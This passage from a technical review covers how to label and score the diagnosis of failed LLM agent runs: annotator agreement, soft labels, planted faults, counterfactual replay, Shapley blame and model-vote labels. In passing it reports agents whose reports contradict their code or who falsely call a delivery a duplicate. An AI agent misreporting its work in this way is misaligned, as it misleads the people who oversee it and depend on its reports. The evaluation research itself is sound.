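In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Chen and colleagues do not say how they weighted the distance between steps, so the 0.64 could reflect many small disagreements or fewer large ones.

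Annotators' confidence is a weak filter for deciding which runs to discuss. On Who&When, annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of the logs, and Zhang and colleagues had them vote on each other's uncertain cases in a second round. If two annotators confidently choose different steps, the run doesn't reach that round, and the third round covers only part of the data. It is safer to discuss every run on which the labels differ, along with the uncertain ones.

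Other teams don't require all annotators to agree. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* used a third annotator to resolve disagreements. In LongRCA Bench, two experts reviewed each dispute against the task, the log and the annotators' written reasons. Qi and colleagues used the step that at least two of three annotators chose.

Dropping disputed runs is quick but distorts the results. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) excluded cases where its two judges disagreed, and warns that the remaining 139 do not show how common any behaviour is. Qi and colleagues dropped 24 of 110 coding runs because no two annotators had chosen the same step. Agreement on the remaining 86 was 66.7%, but across all 110 it would have been about 52%. A diagnostic judge will probably look better on such a benchmark than in use, because the benchmark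 leaves out the most ambiguous runs.

Annotators can agree much more often after discussing the categories they use. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) studied maps of the inputs that had pushed a language model toward a wrong answer. Two annotators classified how well each map explained the error. On coding problems, they agreed in 47.4% of 19 cases before discussing the categories and in 88.2% of 34 cases afterward. Agreement on the type of failure rose from 58.3% of 12 cases to 83.3% of 24. The samples are small, and the task is not agent diagnosis. But the later cases appear to be new, which would mean the annotators had learned a rule they could apply to other cases, not just each other's answers.

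That rule may still be only a convention, because two people can consistently agree to blame the earliest mistake without knowing whether correcting it would have saved the run. *Executable Prefix Values* compared labels with an outside measure, the agent's probability of success at different points in the run. The human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer on 15 of 30 failed runs, but only 2 of the human's 23 labels fell in the interval where the run was decided, and 10 came after the point of no return.

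An experiment can test a label in a way that further discussion can't. For *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators labeled the earliest decisive error in coding runs, with a kappa of 0.78, and resolved their differences through discussion. They also wrote a correction for each agreed step and resumed the agent from there. *TrajAudit* presents the outcome as support for the labels, but not as proof that each step was the only cause.

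Discussion has another weakness. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud et al., 2026) cites research on human groups in which people often fail to bring up information that only some of them have. If only one annotator noticed "page 1 of 2" in the refund run, the group may never hear about it unless everyone reads the written reasons before the meeting.

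Annotators should also record why they changed a label. If a colleague pointed out a line they had missed, the new label rests on better evidence. If the group adopted a rule, the rule belongs in the labelling instructions. To check whether the instructions are now clear enough, a new annotator can label cases without seeing any earlier labels. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a new annotator practised on separate cases, then labelled 150 failures and other material this way.

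### Why experts disagree

Disagreements have different causes, and discussion is the right remedy for only some of them.

| Reason | Example from the refund run | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | One annotator overlooks "page 1 of 2" | Point out the line and let them correct the label |
| Missing evidence | The log omits the search results, so nobody can tell whether the agent saw the newer policy | Recover the data, or record "undetermined" |
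| Different definitions | One annotator labels the earliest mistake (step 3), another the point of no return (step 8) | Choose one definition, or record both steps in separate fields |
| Several real causes | One annotator blames the old policy, another the unread page | Keep both, and note that the run needed both corrections |

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that agreement was easier to reach on failures that leave visible evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report, than on failures that require a judgement about the agent's thinking. Qi and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.54 on which steps contained an error, but only 0.38 on what followed, meaning whether the agent later repaired the error, kept relying on it or never used it again.

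Missing evidence is common in published benchmarks. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably identify the cause of failure in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs contain what each agent wrote but not the prompts and context it received. When they reran the original system for one such case, the recovered inputs largely resolved the ambiguity. Annotators discussing the case without those inputs might have agreed on a cause, but they would have been guessing.

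Different definitions can make compatible labels look contradictory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labelled the earliest step at which a run went off course, then compared its labels with the decisive steps in Who&When. It counted two labels as consistent if its step came at or before the decisive step, and as a real disagreement only if its step came later. Category definitions can also cause disagreement. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* had an initial kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of its narrower categories.

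The ideal actions that annotators propose help show whether their labels differ because they use different definitions or because the failure has several real causes. "Open the current policy" and "open page 2" are compatible, and the refund agent should have done both. "Search the web first" and "write code first" are competing plans, so annotators who propose them disagree about how the agent should work. The team that owns the agent can choose one plan, or accept both and keep both labels.

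### Combining the labels

After correcting slips, the team needs a rule for combining the annotators' labels into one reference label. Of the three invented annotators, one flagged only step 3, another flagged steps 3 and 5, and the third flagged steps 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. The common rules give very different results for these labels.

| Rule | What it keeps | Reference label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | Steps that everyone flagged | 3 |
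| Majority | Steps that at least two of the three flagged | 3, 5 |
| Union | Steps that anyone flagged | 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| Soft label | Every flagged step, with the share of annotators behind it | 3 (100%), 5 (67%), 7, 8 and 10 (33% each) |

Consensus gives a clean label but misses the unread page. If the group reaches consensus by discussion, the result also depends on how the discussion went. The majority rule finds both original mistakes here, but it would have missed step 5 if only one annotator had noticed the page number. The union would still include step 5 in that case, but it mixes causes with their consequences. On MP-Bench, more than half of the steps in the union would be ones that only one annotator marked.

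With soft labels, researchers don't have to settle disagreements between annotators right away. In and colleagues calculate the share of annotators who flagged each step and rank the steps by it, so that developers can start with those that everyone flagged. Language models matched these rankings far better than random guessing did. With only three annotators, however, the shares are coarse. If half of all experts would flag a step, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three annotators flag it, and the same chance that none does.

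Soft labels are also easy to misread. A step's share measures how many people flagged it, not the probability that it caused the failure or the size of its contribution. In the refund run, step 5 has a lower share than step 3, but the run needed both corrections equally. A soft label therefore needs a note on how the causes combine. The team should also keep the original labels, since it can derive any of the other versions from them later.

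### One cause or several

Researchers who want a single root cause usually want to know what to repair. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, studied 307 failures in workflows built on two low-code platforms. In 32% of them, the root cause was in a different component from the one where the failure appeared. In one example, a travel plan broke the user's time limit. The user traced the problem back through seven dependencies to the planning agent, whose instructions had too little detail about how to divide up the task. Changing those instructions fixed the problem. A list of everything that went wrong would have made that repair harder to find. Ma and colleagues criticise an earlier taxonomy because its most frequent failure, "step repetition", describes a symptom and does not identify what a developer should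 change.

In and colleagues reply, in effect, that the single answer is often arbitrary. A task that can be done in several sensible ways may also have several sensible accounts of where the agents went wrong, and a judge trained on one label per run learns to leave the others out. Their data support this less firmly than they suggest, because their annotators marked incorrect actions rather than causes. But the refund run needed two corrections, which shows that the problem is real.

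Much of the disagreement goes away if annotators distinguish independent errors from errors that follow from an earlier one. Ma and colleagues' travel plan failed because of one mistake and its consequences, so one label is enough. The refund run contains two independent mistakes, so its label should include steps 3 and 5 but not steps 7 and 8, which only carried those mistakes forward. LongRCA Bench has a similar rule against labelling steps that only pass an error on. With that rule, the researchers settled nearly all their disagreements and discarded only 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity or defective labels. However, they allowed only one root cause per run, so they would have left step 5 out of the refund run's label.

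A team that records every cause but needs a primary one for its statistics can choose it by a fixed order. Teymoorianfard and colleagues recorded every communication failure that contributed to a wrong decision by a team of robots. They treated as primary the failure that came first in an order running from information no robot obtained to faulty reasoning about information all of them had. For the refund agent, the order could be the sequence of steps, which would make step 3 primary and keep step 5 on record. If the shop later wants to rank causes by cost instead, it can recalculate the primary cause without anyone rereading the runs.

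## Labels from injected faults, replay and model votes

Expert labels are slow to collect, and usually the only check on them is another expert's reading. Researchers have three ways to get labels without asking an expert to read every run. They can plant an error at a known step of a run that would otherwise succeed, replay a failed run with one action changed and let the agent continue from there, or ask several language models for a diagnosis and keep the majority's answer. A label from a planted error shows where the error entered the run, one from a replay shows where a single change would have made the run succeed, and one from a vote shows only which step most of the models chose.

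### Planting a fault

A researcher would plant the outdated policy in a successful refund run, in which the agent opened the current policy, read both pages of orders and refunded $60. A program called an injector replaces the policy text returned at step 3 with the old version, then lets the agent continue. If the agent refunds $30, the run fails and is labeled step 3, without anyone having to read the transcript to find where the error entered.

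However, the agent often recovers from the injected fault, so there is no failure to label. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) studied agents that answer a question through a chain of searches, or hops. They emptied a search result, replaced it with irrelevant documents, or added a false or outdated claim, then let the agent continue. On three-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, the agent still answered correctly 82% to 84% of the time, so 584 injections produced only 100 failures. On HotpotQA, another dataset, 376 injections produced 11 failures.

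Leaving out the recovered runs is reasonable, but it makes the remaining failures a selected group. In the MuSiQue experiment, the failures from faults at hops 1, 2 and 3 came from largely different questions, with an overlap of 14% to 29% between any two groups. A judge may therefore do worse on hop 2 than on hop 1 because the hop 2 questions were harder.

The planted fault may also not have caused the failure. Pothuru and colleagues used only questions the agent had answered correctly before the injection, but an agent's choices vary between attempts, so some runs might have failed anyway. Resuming the same runs without injecting the fault would show how many. Pothuru and colleagues call for this control but had not yet run it.

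Planted faults can look unlike real ones. For a question in the same study about the president of the country that set up a truth commission with Indonesia, the injector replaced "East Timor" in the evidence with a person's name, "Chris Harrison". Practice at spotting corrupted text may not help a judge notice a policy that is merely out of date. Odd faults can still be hard to find, and only one of the five diagnostic methods tested on this run identified the right hop.

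Models score higher on planted faults overall. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on several benchmarks, including Who&When Pro, whose builders planted errors in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. GPT-5.6 Luna, judging step by step, named the labelled step in 63.6% of that benchmark's text runs. On the natural failures in Who&When, it scored 32.0% for the automatically assembled systems and 19.0% for Magentic-One. Length explains part of the gap, because the text runs in Who&When Pro average only about six steps and a random guess is right 26% of the time. Even so, a team can't assume that a judge's score on planted faults will hold for its own agent's failures.

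### Clean runs as a control

Every run with a planted fault has a control, the same run without the fault. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, uses these controls to test whether a judge responds to the fault at all. The runs come from a simulated support desk, where the agent follows a script that always uses the correct procedure. An injector then changes one step, for example so that the agent issues a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. The judges evaluate 300 faulty runs, covering six types of fault, and 100 clean ones.

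One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply exactly as it was in the clean run, so the judge had no way of detecting them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. Reported alone, those figures would look like partial success, but the judge flagged the clean twins just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference:

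paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged

For these four types, the result was zero. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. (With only 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.)

Results from a smaller model show why clean runs matter for diagnosis too. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its verdicts were useless. Yet it named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, or 75%. A team that tested it only on failed runs might conclude from the 75% that it had a good diagnostic judge. To check, the team could give the judge the clean twin of a faulty run, tell it that the run failed, and see whether it blames the same step. If it usually does, something other than the fault is determining its answer.

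Clean twins don't make the faults more realistic. One type of fault adds an invented promise to the reply, using one of four fixed sentences. The step-checking judge caught one of these sentences all 8 times it appeared but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs, so its score depends heavily on how often the injector picked that sentence. Mohammadi also let a language model run the support desk for 60 episodes. An automatic checker found faults in 13, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge flagged 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 injected early stops.

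### Replaying a failed run with one action changed

Counterfactual replay avoids the problem of unnatural faults by starting from the agent's own failures. ReplayRCA, the benchmark by Canale and Soulis set in a simulated shop, uses it to score diagnoses in five steps:

1. The judge reads the whole failed run. It learns that the run failed, but not why.
2. It names one step and one replacement action.
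3. A program restores the shop to its state just before that step. To do so, it repeats all the earlier actions and checks that each produces exactly the same result as before.
4. The program carries out the replacement action, and the same agent continues alone until it finishes. This happens five times, because the agent's later choices vary.
5. The program does the same five times with the agent's original action in place of the replacement.

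The score is the difference between the two success rates:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement action − success rate after the original action

The program discards or shortens any free text in the replacement action, so the judge can't use it to pass advice to the agent. If the agent then succeeds more often, the action itself caused the improvement.

Without the subtraction, a judge would get credit when an agent would have succeeded on a second try anyway. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, presumably in part because restarting from an early step is close to a fresh attempt. The share varies between settings, and in *Repair or Resample?* unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures.

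*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test. A language model writes three replacements for a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. The test doesn't compare the replacements with the original action. If a restart alone succeeded 27.7% of the time, at least one of three independent tries would succeed 62% of the time. On three of the four benchmarks, a model predicts the continuation's outcome instead of running it. The reported repair rate of 42.7% of failures is therefore not comparable with a ReplayRCA score.

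ReplayRCA's control works best on failures that persist. Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and rarely recovered when restarted just before its first irreversible action. Of 124 failures, 62 met both conditions. The results provide little evidence about mistakes that an agent makes only occasionally.

Thirteen models diagnosed these 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, at +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from +40 to +63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3, but reached +47.4 when allowed to reason for longer. With 78 pairs of models to compare, some large differences will appear by chance. After correcting for this, Canale and Soulis found no reliable difference between any two models. The scores show that current models can repair roughly a third to a half of persistent failures with a single action.

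Single diagnoses are less stable than these averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs twice, it chose the same step in 74% of them, and its score on a given run changed by 21 points on average. A team that wants a label for a particular run should therefore replay several proposed repairs.

Small differences between diagnoses can also matter a great deal. In one 44-step run, an agent handled a customer's claim for late deliveries but sent an email that failed the final check. The models proposed these repairs:

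| Replacement action | Models | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Causal repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 or +80 |
| Step 34: look up one order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

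Three models chose step 34, but the effect depended on which order they looked up. The model that chose step 42 was one step away from the most popular answer, yet its repair did harm. The checker had found only the email wrong, so the original refund was correct, and the replacement added an irreversible mistake. Scoring by the distance between step numbers would have made this diagnosis look nearly right.

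### An effective repair can come after the original mistake

ReplayRCA rewards a judge for finding an action that rescues the run, even if the run first went wrong at an earlier step. In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent skips reading the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and making it issue the right refund are both valid repairs, so either can earn full credit.

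The refund run shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that the agent always fails after its original actions, and that it would open the second page of orders in one continuation out of five. The unread page keeps its label at step 5, but its correction takes the place of step 6, because the agent was right to read page 1 first. The scores would be:

| Replacement action | Result | Causal repair |
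| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 3: open the current policy | The agent refunds $40 in four continuations and $60 in one | +20 |
| Step 6: open page 2 of the orders | The agent refunds $30 every time | 0 |
| Step 8: refund $60 | The refund is correct every time | +100 |

The replacement at step 8 gets the highest score, but the labelling rules exclude it because nothing the agent had read indicated $60. A judge would have to get that amount from another source or guess it. An engineer would also learn little from the repair beyond what the grader had already shown.

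The zero for opening page 2 is just as misleading, because the run needed this correction as well as the one at step 3. A failed replay shows that one particular action was not enough, but the step may still be at fault. ReplayRCA's results fit this. In the 13 runs where the checker found at least three kinds of error, the average score across models was only +13.4 points, against +73.5 in the 12 runs that lacked only a refund and a complete email. For 5 of the 62 runs, no model produced a single successful repair. Canale and Soulis accept the limitation and say that a study of why agents fail also needs attribution labels.

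The step identified as the cause of a failure also depends on what happens after the repair. Pothuru and colleagues could measure this because they knew where they had planted each fault. They tried two repair methods that used the correct answer to the question. In one, they repaired a single hop and kept all the later search results. In the other, they repaired the hop and let the agent search again from there. With both methods, they started at the earliest hop and stopped at the first repair that worked.

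| Changed fact | Later results kept | Agent searches again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At hop 1 | 88% correct | 92% correct |
| At hop 2 | 59% correct | 14% correct |

When the fault was at hop 2, letting the agent search again usually identified the wrong hop. This is probably because restarting from hop 1 also let the agent redo hop 2, this time with clean documents. The run then succeeded, and hop 1 was blamed although nothing had gone wrong there. Replaying the original action as a control, as in ReplayRCA, would have exposed many of these cases.

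### Errors that interact

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step without a proposed correction. It restores the run to just before the step and has the same model make that decision again many times, with the same information. If the run now fails less often, the outcome depended on that decision. The method can't detect a mistake the agent makes every time. If the refund agent always opens the first policy in the search results, repeating step 3 will never lead it to open the current one.

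Repeating an early step also means repeating every later decision, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference, and calls that step the point of commitment. In the refund run, that point can be no later than step 8, where the refund became final.

Testing one step at a time doesn't work when errors interact. It finds no cause in the refund run, which needed both corrections. If a run fails only when two errors occur together, correcting either one makes the run succeed, so each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a game theory method for sharing a joint result among contributors.

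In the refund run, blame can be split by correcting both mistakes and then putting them back one at a time. If the old policy (step 3) goes back first, the run fails and adding the unread page (step 5) changes nothing, so step 3 gets all the blame. In the opposite order, step 5 gets it all. Averaging the two orders gives each step half.

The calculation also gives each step half the blame when a run fails only if both errors are present. The error put back first does no harm and the second causes the failure, so each step again gets all the blame in one order and none in the other. An engineer therefore can't tell from equal shares whether one correction would be enough, so the label has to record that separately.

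Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step model in which failure required errors at two particular steps. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for the third, which together are close to the exact total of 0.91. This shows that the calculation works when the right answer is known, but Shah did not validate it on failures of real agents. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Twelve steps can combine in 4,096 ways, so Shah samples some of the possible orders instead of trying them all.

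### Hidden state and randomness

Replay assumes that the restored run is in its earlier state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested this on 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. They reran the recorded code without a language model, so every run should have gone exactly as before. With the documented settings, only 42 runs reproduced the original printed output, database changes and final verdict. Also resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised the number to 68.

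Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login token. When Liu and Lu compared only the database changes and the verdict, the two settings gave different results for four runs.

Even replays that passed every check could behave differently afterwards. In one run, both versions of the replay matched the original on everything Liu and Lu compared, but one had used the same login token throughout and the other had used 20 different ones. After an added logout command, the first version rejected a request that the second still accepted. An agent continuing from these two states could succeed in one and fail in the other, regardless of the diagnosis. Liu and Lu did not measure how often this affects a repair.

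The model also adds randomness. Shah notes that models run by outside providers can give different answers even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice, and recommends reporting how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. Running several continuations averages out this randomness, but it can't correct a badly restored state. Replaying the original action from the same restored state makes the comparison fair, because both sides then share the error, but the situation may still differ slightly from the one in which the agent failed.

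Anyone publishing labels from replay should therefore say what they compared after restoring a run, how they handled random numbers and how many replays never finished. For the refund agent, a replay has to restore the login session, the clock and any record that the ticket has already received its one refund, as well as the order database.

### Votes by several models

Voting doesn't require restoring the agent's environment, so it works on almost any log. Jin and colleagues used it to label 1,496 failed runs for training an attribution model. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read a whole run and named the step that caused the failure.

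| Result of the vote | Runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All valid answers agreed | 766 | 51% |
| Two of three agreed | 346 | 23% |
| Sent to manual review | 384 | 26% |

Jin and colleagues follow Who&When's definition of the cause, which depends on whether a corrected run would succeed. But the models decided this by reading, without any reruns during labelling, so their votes can't show whether the correction would have worked.

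The labels still contain useful information. After training on them, Jin and colleagues' model identified the step that human experts had labelled in 45.4% of Who&When's automatically assembled runs and 33.3% of its Magentic-One runs. The best alternative reached 39.8% and 24.1%. But labels that are good enough for training may not be good enough for testing, because a model can learn despite some wrong labels, while a wrong label in a test can cause a judge's correct answer to be marked as an error.

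Three matching answers are weaker evidence than they would be if the models made their mistakes independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their mistakes were independent.

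Kohli converts the overlap between mistakes into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 give a result of about 2.2 votes, and three models with the same correlation give about 1.7. The correlation may well be different for failure diagnosis. A run has many steps that a model could wrongly blame, so two models are less likely to pick the same one by chance, but a misleading explanation in the transcript can lead all of them to the same wrong step.

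Shared mistakes are an even bigger problem when the votes are used to test another model. Suppose all three voters accept the refund agent's claim that the third delivery was a duplicate, and blame only the outdated policy. A fourth model that makes the same mistake will match the label, while one that blames the unread page will get no credit for it.

Labels from model votes can rank a worse judge above a better one when the worse judge shares the voters' mistakes. Suppose the vote picks the wrong step in 20 of 100 runs. One judge names the true step in 64 of the other 80 runs and repeats the voters' mistake in 14 of the 20. It scores 78% against the vote, although it can be right in at most 70 runs. A second judge is right in 80% of each group, or 80 runs in total. It matches 64 of the correct labels but almost none of the wrong ones, so it scores about 64%.

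Canale and Soulis compared the two kinds of scoring on their 62 failures. For each model, they used the step that the other 12 models chose most often as the label. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this label most often, in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth in causal repair. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

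Some of that gap is probably noise. Rankings of the models by repair on two random halves of the runs had an average correlation of only 0.47, so no other measure could be expected to match the repair ranking closely. Replacements also tended to do better at the step most other models chose, scoring +48.1 points on average, compared with +30.5 elsewhere. Agreement between models is therefore a reasonable way to choose which steps to replay first, but a poor substitute for replaying them.

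If votes are the only option, the judge under test should come from a different model family than the voters, although Kohli's results suggest that this removes only part of the overlap. Experts should also review a random sample of the runs where the vote was unanimous. Jin and colleagues manually reviewed only the runs without a majority, which can't catch a mistake that all three models share.

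### Costs and blind spots

The methods are most useful together. The shop could have several models suggest which step caused each failed refund, replay the suggested repairs in a test copy of its systems, one at a time and in pairs, and ask experts about the runs that remain unclear. It could also plant faults to check that the judge flags known errors and doesn't flag clean runs.

| Method | What it costs | What it can verify | Where it misleads |
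| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault injection | Successful runs that the team can resume; about six injections per failure on MuSiQue | Where the error entered and, with clean twins, whether the judge responds to it | Faults can look artificial, and the runs that still fail may be unusual |
| Replay with a replacement action | A restorable environment and an automatic check of the outcome; ten continuations per diagnosis in ReplayRCA | Whether one changed action makes the agent more likely to succeed | It can reward a late repair over the original mistake, and gives little or no credit for half of a two-part correction |
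| Repeating a decision, with Shapley values | Many continuations for each combination of steps | How much the outcome depended on each decision, including decisions that interact | It misses mistakes the agent makes every time, and equal shares don't show whether one correction is enough |
| Model votes | One call to each model per run, plus expert review of the runs without a majority (26% in ReCast) | Only that the models agree | Shared mistakes become labels, and a judge that makes the same mistakes scores too high |

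## Scoring the judge against the labels

Once a team has reference labels, it can measure how often the judge's diagnoses match them. It should use held-out runs, meaning runs that nobody used to write or adjust the judge's prompt. Holding out whole tasks is safer than holding out single runs. If ten failed runs come from the same customer's ticket, a prompt tuned on five of them will do well on the other five without being any better on new tickets.

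### Steps, windows and rankings

Exact-step accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge's first choice is the labelled step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent, which is easier because one agent usually takes many steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of Magentic-One runs from Who&When and the right step in 36%. Agent accuracy can also be high without much understanding of the run. On the same kind of run, Naagarajan and Streif found the right agent 66% of the time using simple text signals, such as error messages and repeated wording, against 50% for GPT-4o. Agent accuracy is useless on the refund run, which has only one agent.

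Other measures allow near misses or several answers. A tolerance window counts any step within a fixed distance of the labelled step as correct. Top-k accuracy counts a run as correct if the labelled step is among the judge's first k choices. Precision is the share of the judge's named steps that are in the label, and recall is the share of the labelled steps that the judge named.

When annotators disagree, a ranking score can use the whole soft label, usually normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). For each step the judge lists, nDCG takes the share of annotators who flagged it and divides that share by log₂(rank + 1), so the first step counts in full, the second at 63% and the third at 50%. It then adds up the results and divides the total by the highest total possible for a list of that length.

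Suppose three judges diagnose the refund run. The single label is step 3, and the full cause is steps 3 and 5 together. The soft label from the three invented annotators is 100% for step 3, 67% for step 5, and 33% each for steps 7, 8 and 10.

| Measure | Judge A: step 3 | Judge B: steps 8, 3, 5 | Judge C: step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact step | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Within one step | Right | Wrong | Right |
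| Top three | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Precision for steps 3 and 5 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Recall for steps 3 and 5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| nDCG, first three steps | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0 |

For judge B, the nDCG total is 0.33 + 0.63 + 0.33 = 1.30, and the best possible total is 1.59. Judge B is the only one that found both corrections the run needed, yet it scores zero on exact-step accuracy, the measure papers report most often. Judge C attributes the failure to the step where the agent correctly looked up the customer's account, and that answer counts as correct with a window of one step.

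Accepting answers within a few steps of the label raises published scores considerably. *FALAT* (2026) reports exact-step accuracy of 22% to 29% on the Magentic-One runs, and up to 53% within five steps. That window covers 11 steps, the labeled step and five on either side, and these runs average about 52 steps, so a random guess would land inside it about one time in five. A windowed score needs a baseline with the same window. On TRAIL, a set of 143 real agent runs with annotated errors, Naagarajan and Streif found that GPT-4o came within two steps of the label in 18% of runs and never named the exact step.

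Some judges score every step instead of naming one. For these, Jin and colleagues also report AUROC, the chance that a labelled step scores higher than an unlabelled one. On long runs, AUROC can be very high even when the judge would send an engineer to the wrong step. For example, a judge that ranks the labelled step sixth out of 100 has still placed it above 95% of the others. Jin and colleagues consider a related measure, AUPRC, more informative when only one step in many is labelled.

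Differences in step numbering and answer format can distort any of these scores. Some logs number their steps from zero and others from one, so Deng and colleagues convert every prediction to the benchmark's numbering before scoring. Naagarajan and Streif ran Who&When's step-by-step code with a 7-billion-parameter model and got 4% on the automatically assembled systems, where the original paper reports 25.5% with a larger model. The code records an error only if the reply opens with a fixed phrase, and the small model often answered in another format or flagged no error.

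### Precision and recall for each cause

Overall accuracy can hide that a judge is good at diagnosing one kind of failure and poor at another. If the judge gives "outdated source" as the cause in 50 refund runs, and 35 of those are among the 40 runs labeled with that cause, its precision for that cause is 70% (35/50) and its recall is 88% (35/40).

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds a separate judge for each of several kinds of error and tests the judges on 59 runs from TRAIL with 281 annotated errors. It counts an error as caught if a judge described it, and as located if the judge also cited the right step.

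| Kind of error | Labelled errors | Caught: precision | Caught: recall | Located: precision | Located: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calling | 128 | 88% | 97% | 88% | 41% |
| Tool selection | 104 | 65% | 97% | 78% | 64% |
| Plan adherence | 64 | 51% | 89% | 62% | 86% |
| Plan quality | 15 | 37% | 67% | 35% | 53% |

Together, the judges caught 95% of the errors, but this recall figure doesn't count false alarms. About half of what the plan-adherence judge reported was wrong. The tool-calling judge flagged nearly every faulty call but cited the right step for only 41% of them, so an engineer could use it to count faulty calls but not to locate them. The figures for plan quality rest on 15 errors and could easily be very different on another sample.

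The judge needs higher precision on labels that lead to slower repairs. The shop can tolerate false alarms about "outdated source" because checking whether a policy is out of date takes a minute. Rewriting the order tool takes days, so a judge that recommends it should seldom be wrong.

Planting errors makes it easier to get the many examples of each cause that per-cause scores need. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs made this way. Deng and colleagues note that even some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer, so the scoring has to accept any of them.

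### What a rule can score without reading the run

A judge's accuracy means little if the labels tend to fall in the same place. A positional baseline shows how far position alone would get. Naagarajan and Streif calculate it from the labels that a benchmark has already published:

1. Score three rules on every run: always name the first step, always name the middle step, and always name the last. Work out the expected score of a random guess as well.
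2. Choose the best of the three rules on a random half of the runs, and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this for 2,000 random splits and take the average. Choosing and scoring the rule on the same runs would make it look slightly better than it is.
3. Subtract that accuracy from the judge's: lift = judge's accuracy − accuracy of the best positional rule.

They also calculate an interval for the lift, test whether it could be due to chance, and make the test stricter when comparing many judges. A positive lift shows that the judge used something other than those three positions. A lift of zero or less doesn't show that it ignored the content, since a judge can read a run carefully and still score no better than a strong rule.

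Their own benchmark, SILENT-Bench, shows how strong a rule can be. Its agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and a run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. A program finds the decisive step by checking, after each step, whether the correct actions could still produce that state. In the refund run, step 8 would be decisive because the right refund would no longer be possible after it. If the agent had instead handed the ticket to staff after step 6, the right refund would still have been possible, so no step would be decisive. SILENT-Bench labels such a run at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end.

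| Customers and agent | Failed runs | Always last | Random guess | Best method in the main comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, Llama 3.1 70B | 39 | 67% | 14% | 31% |
| Airline, Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 88% | 50% | 53% |
| Retail, Llama 3.1 8B | 110 | 96% | 31% | 12% |
| Airline, Gemma 2 27B | 27 | 41% | 11% | 44% |
| Airline, Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 15% | 11% | 32% |

The widely quoted range of 67% to 96% covers only the three Llama rows of SILENT-Bench, 183 failures in all, and doesn't describe the rest of that benchmark or Who&When. Of the 34 failures in the second row, 14 have only one step, so every rule gets them right.

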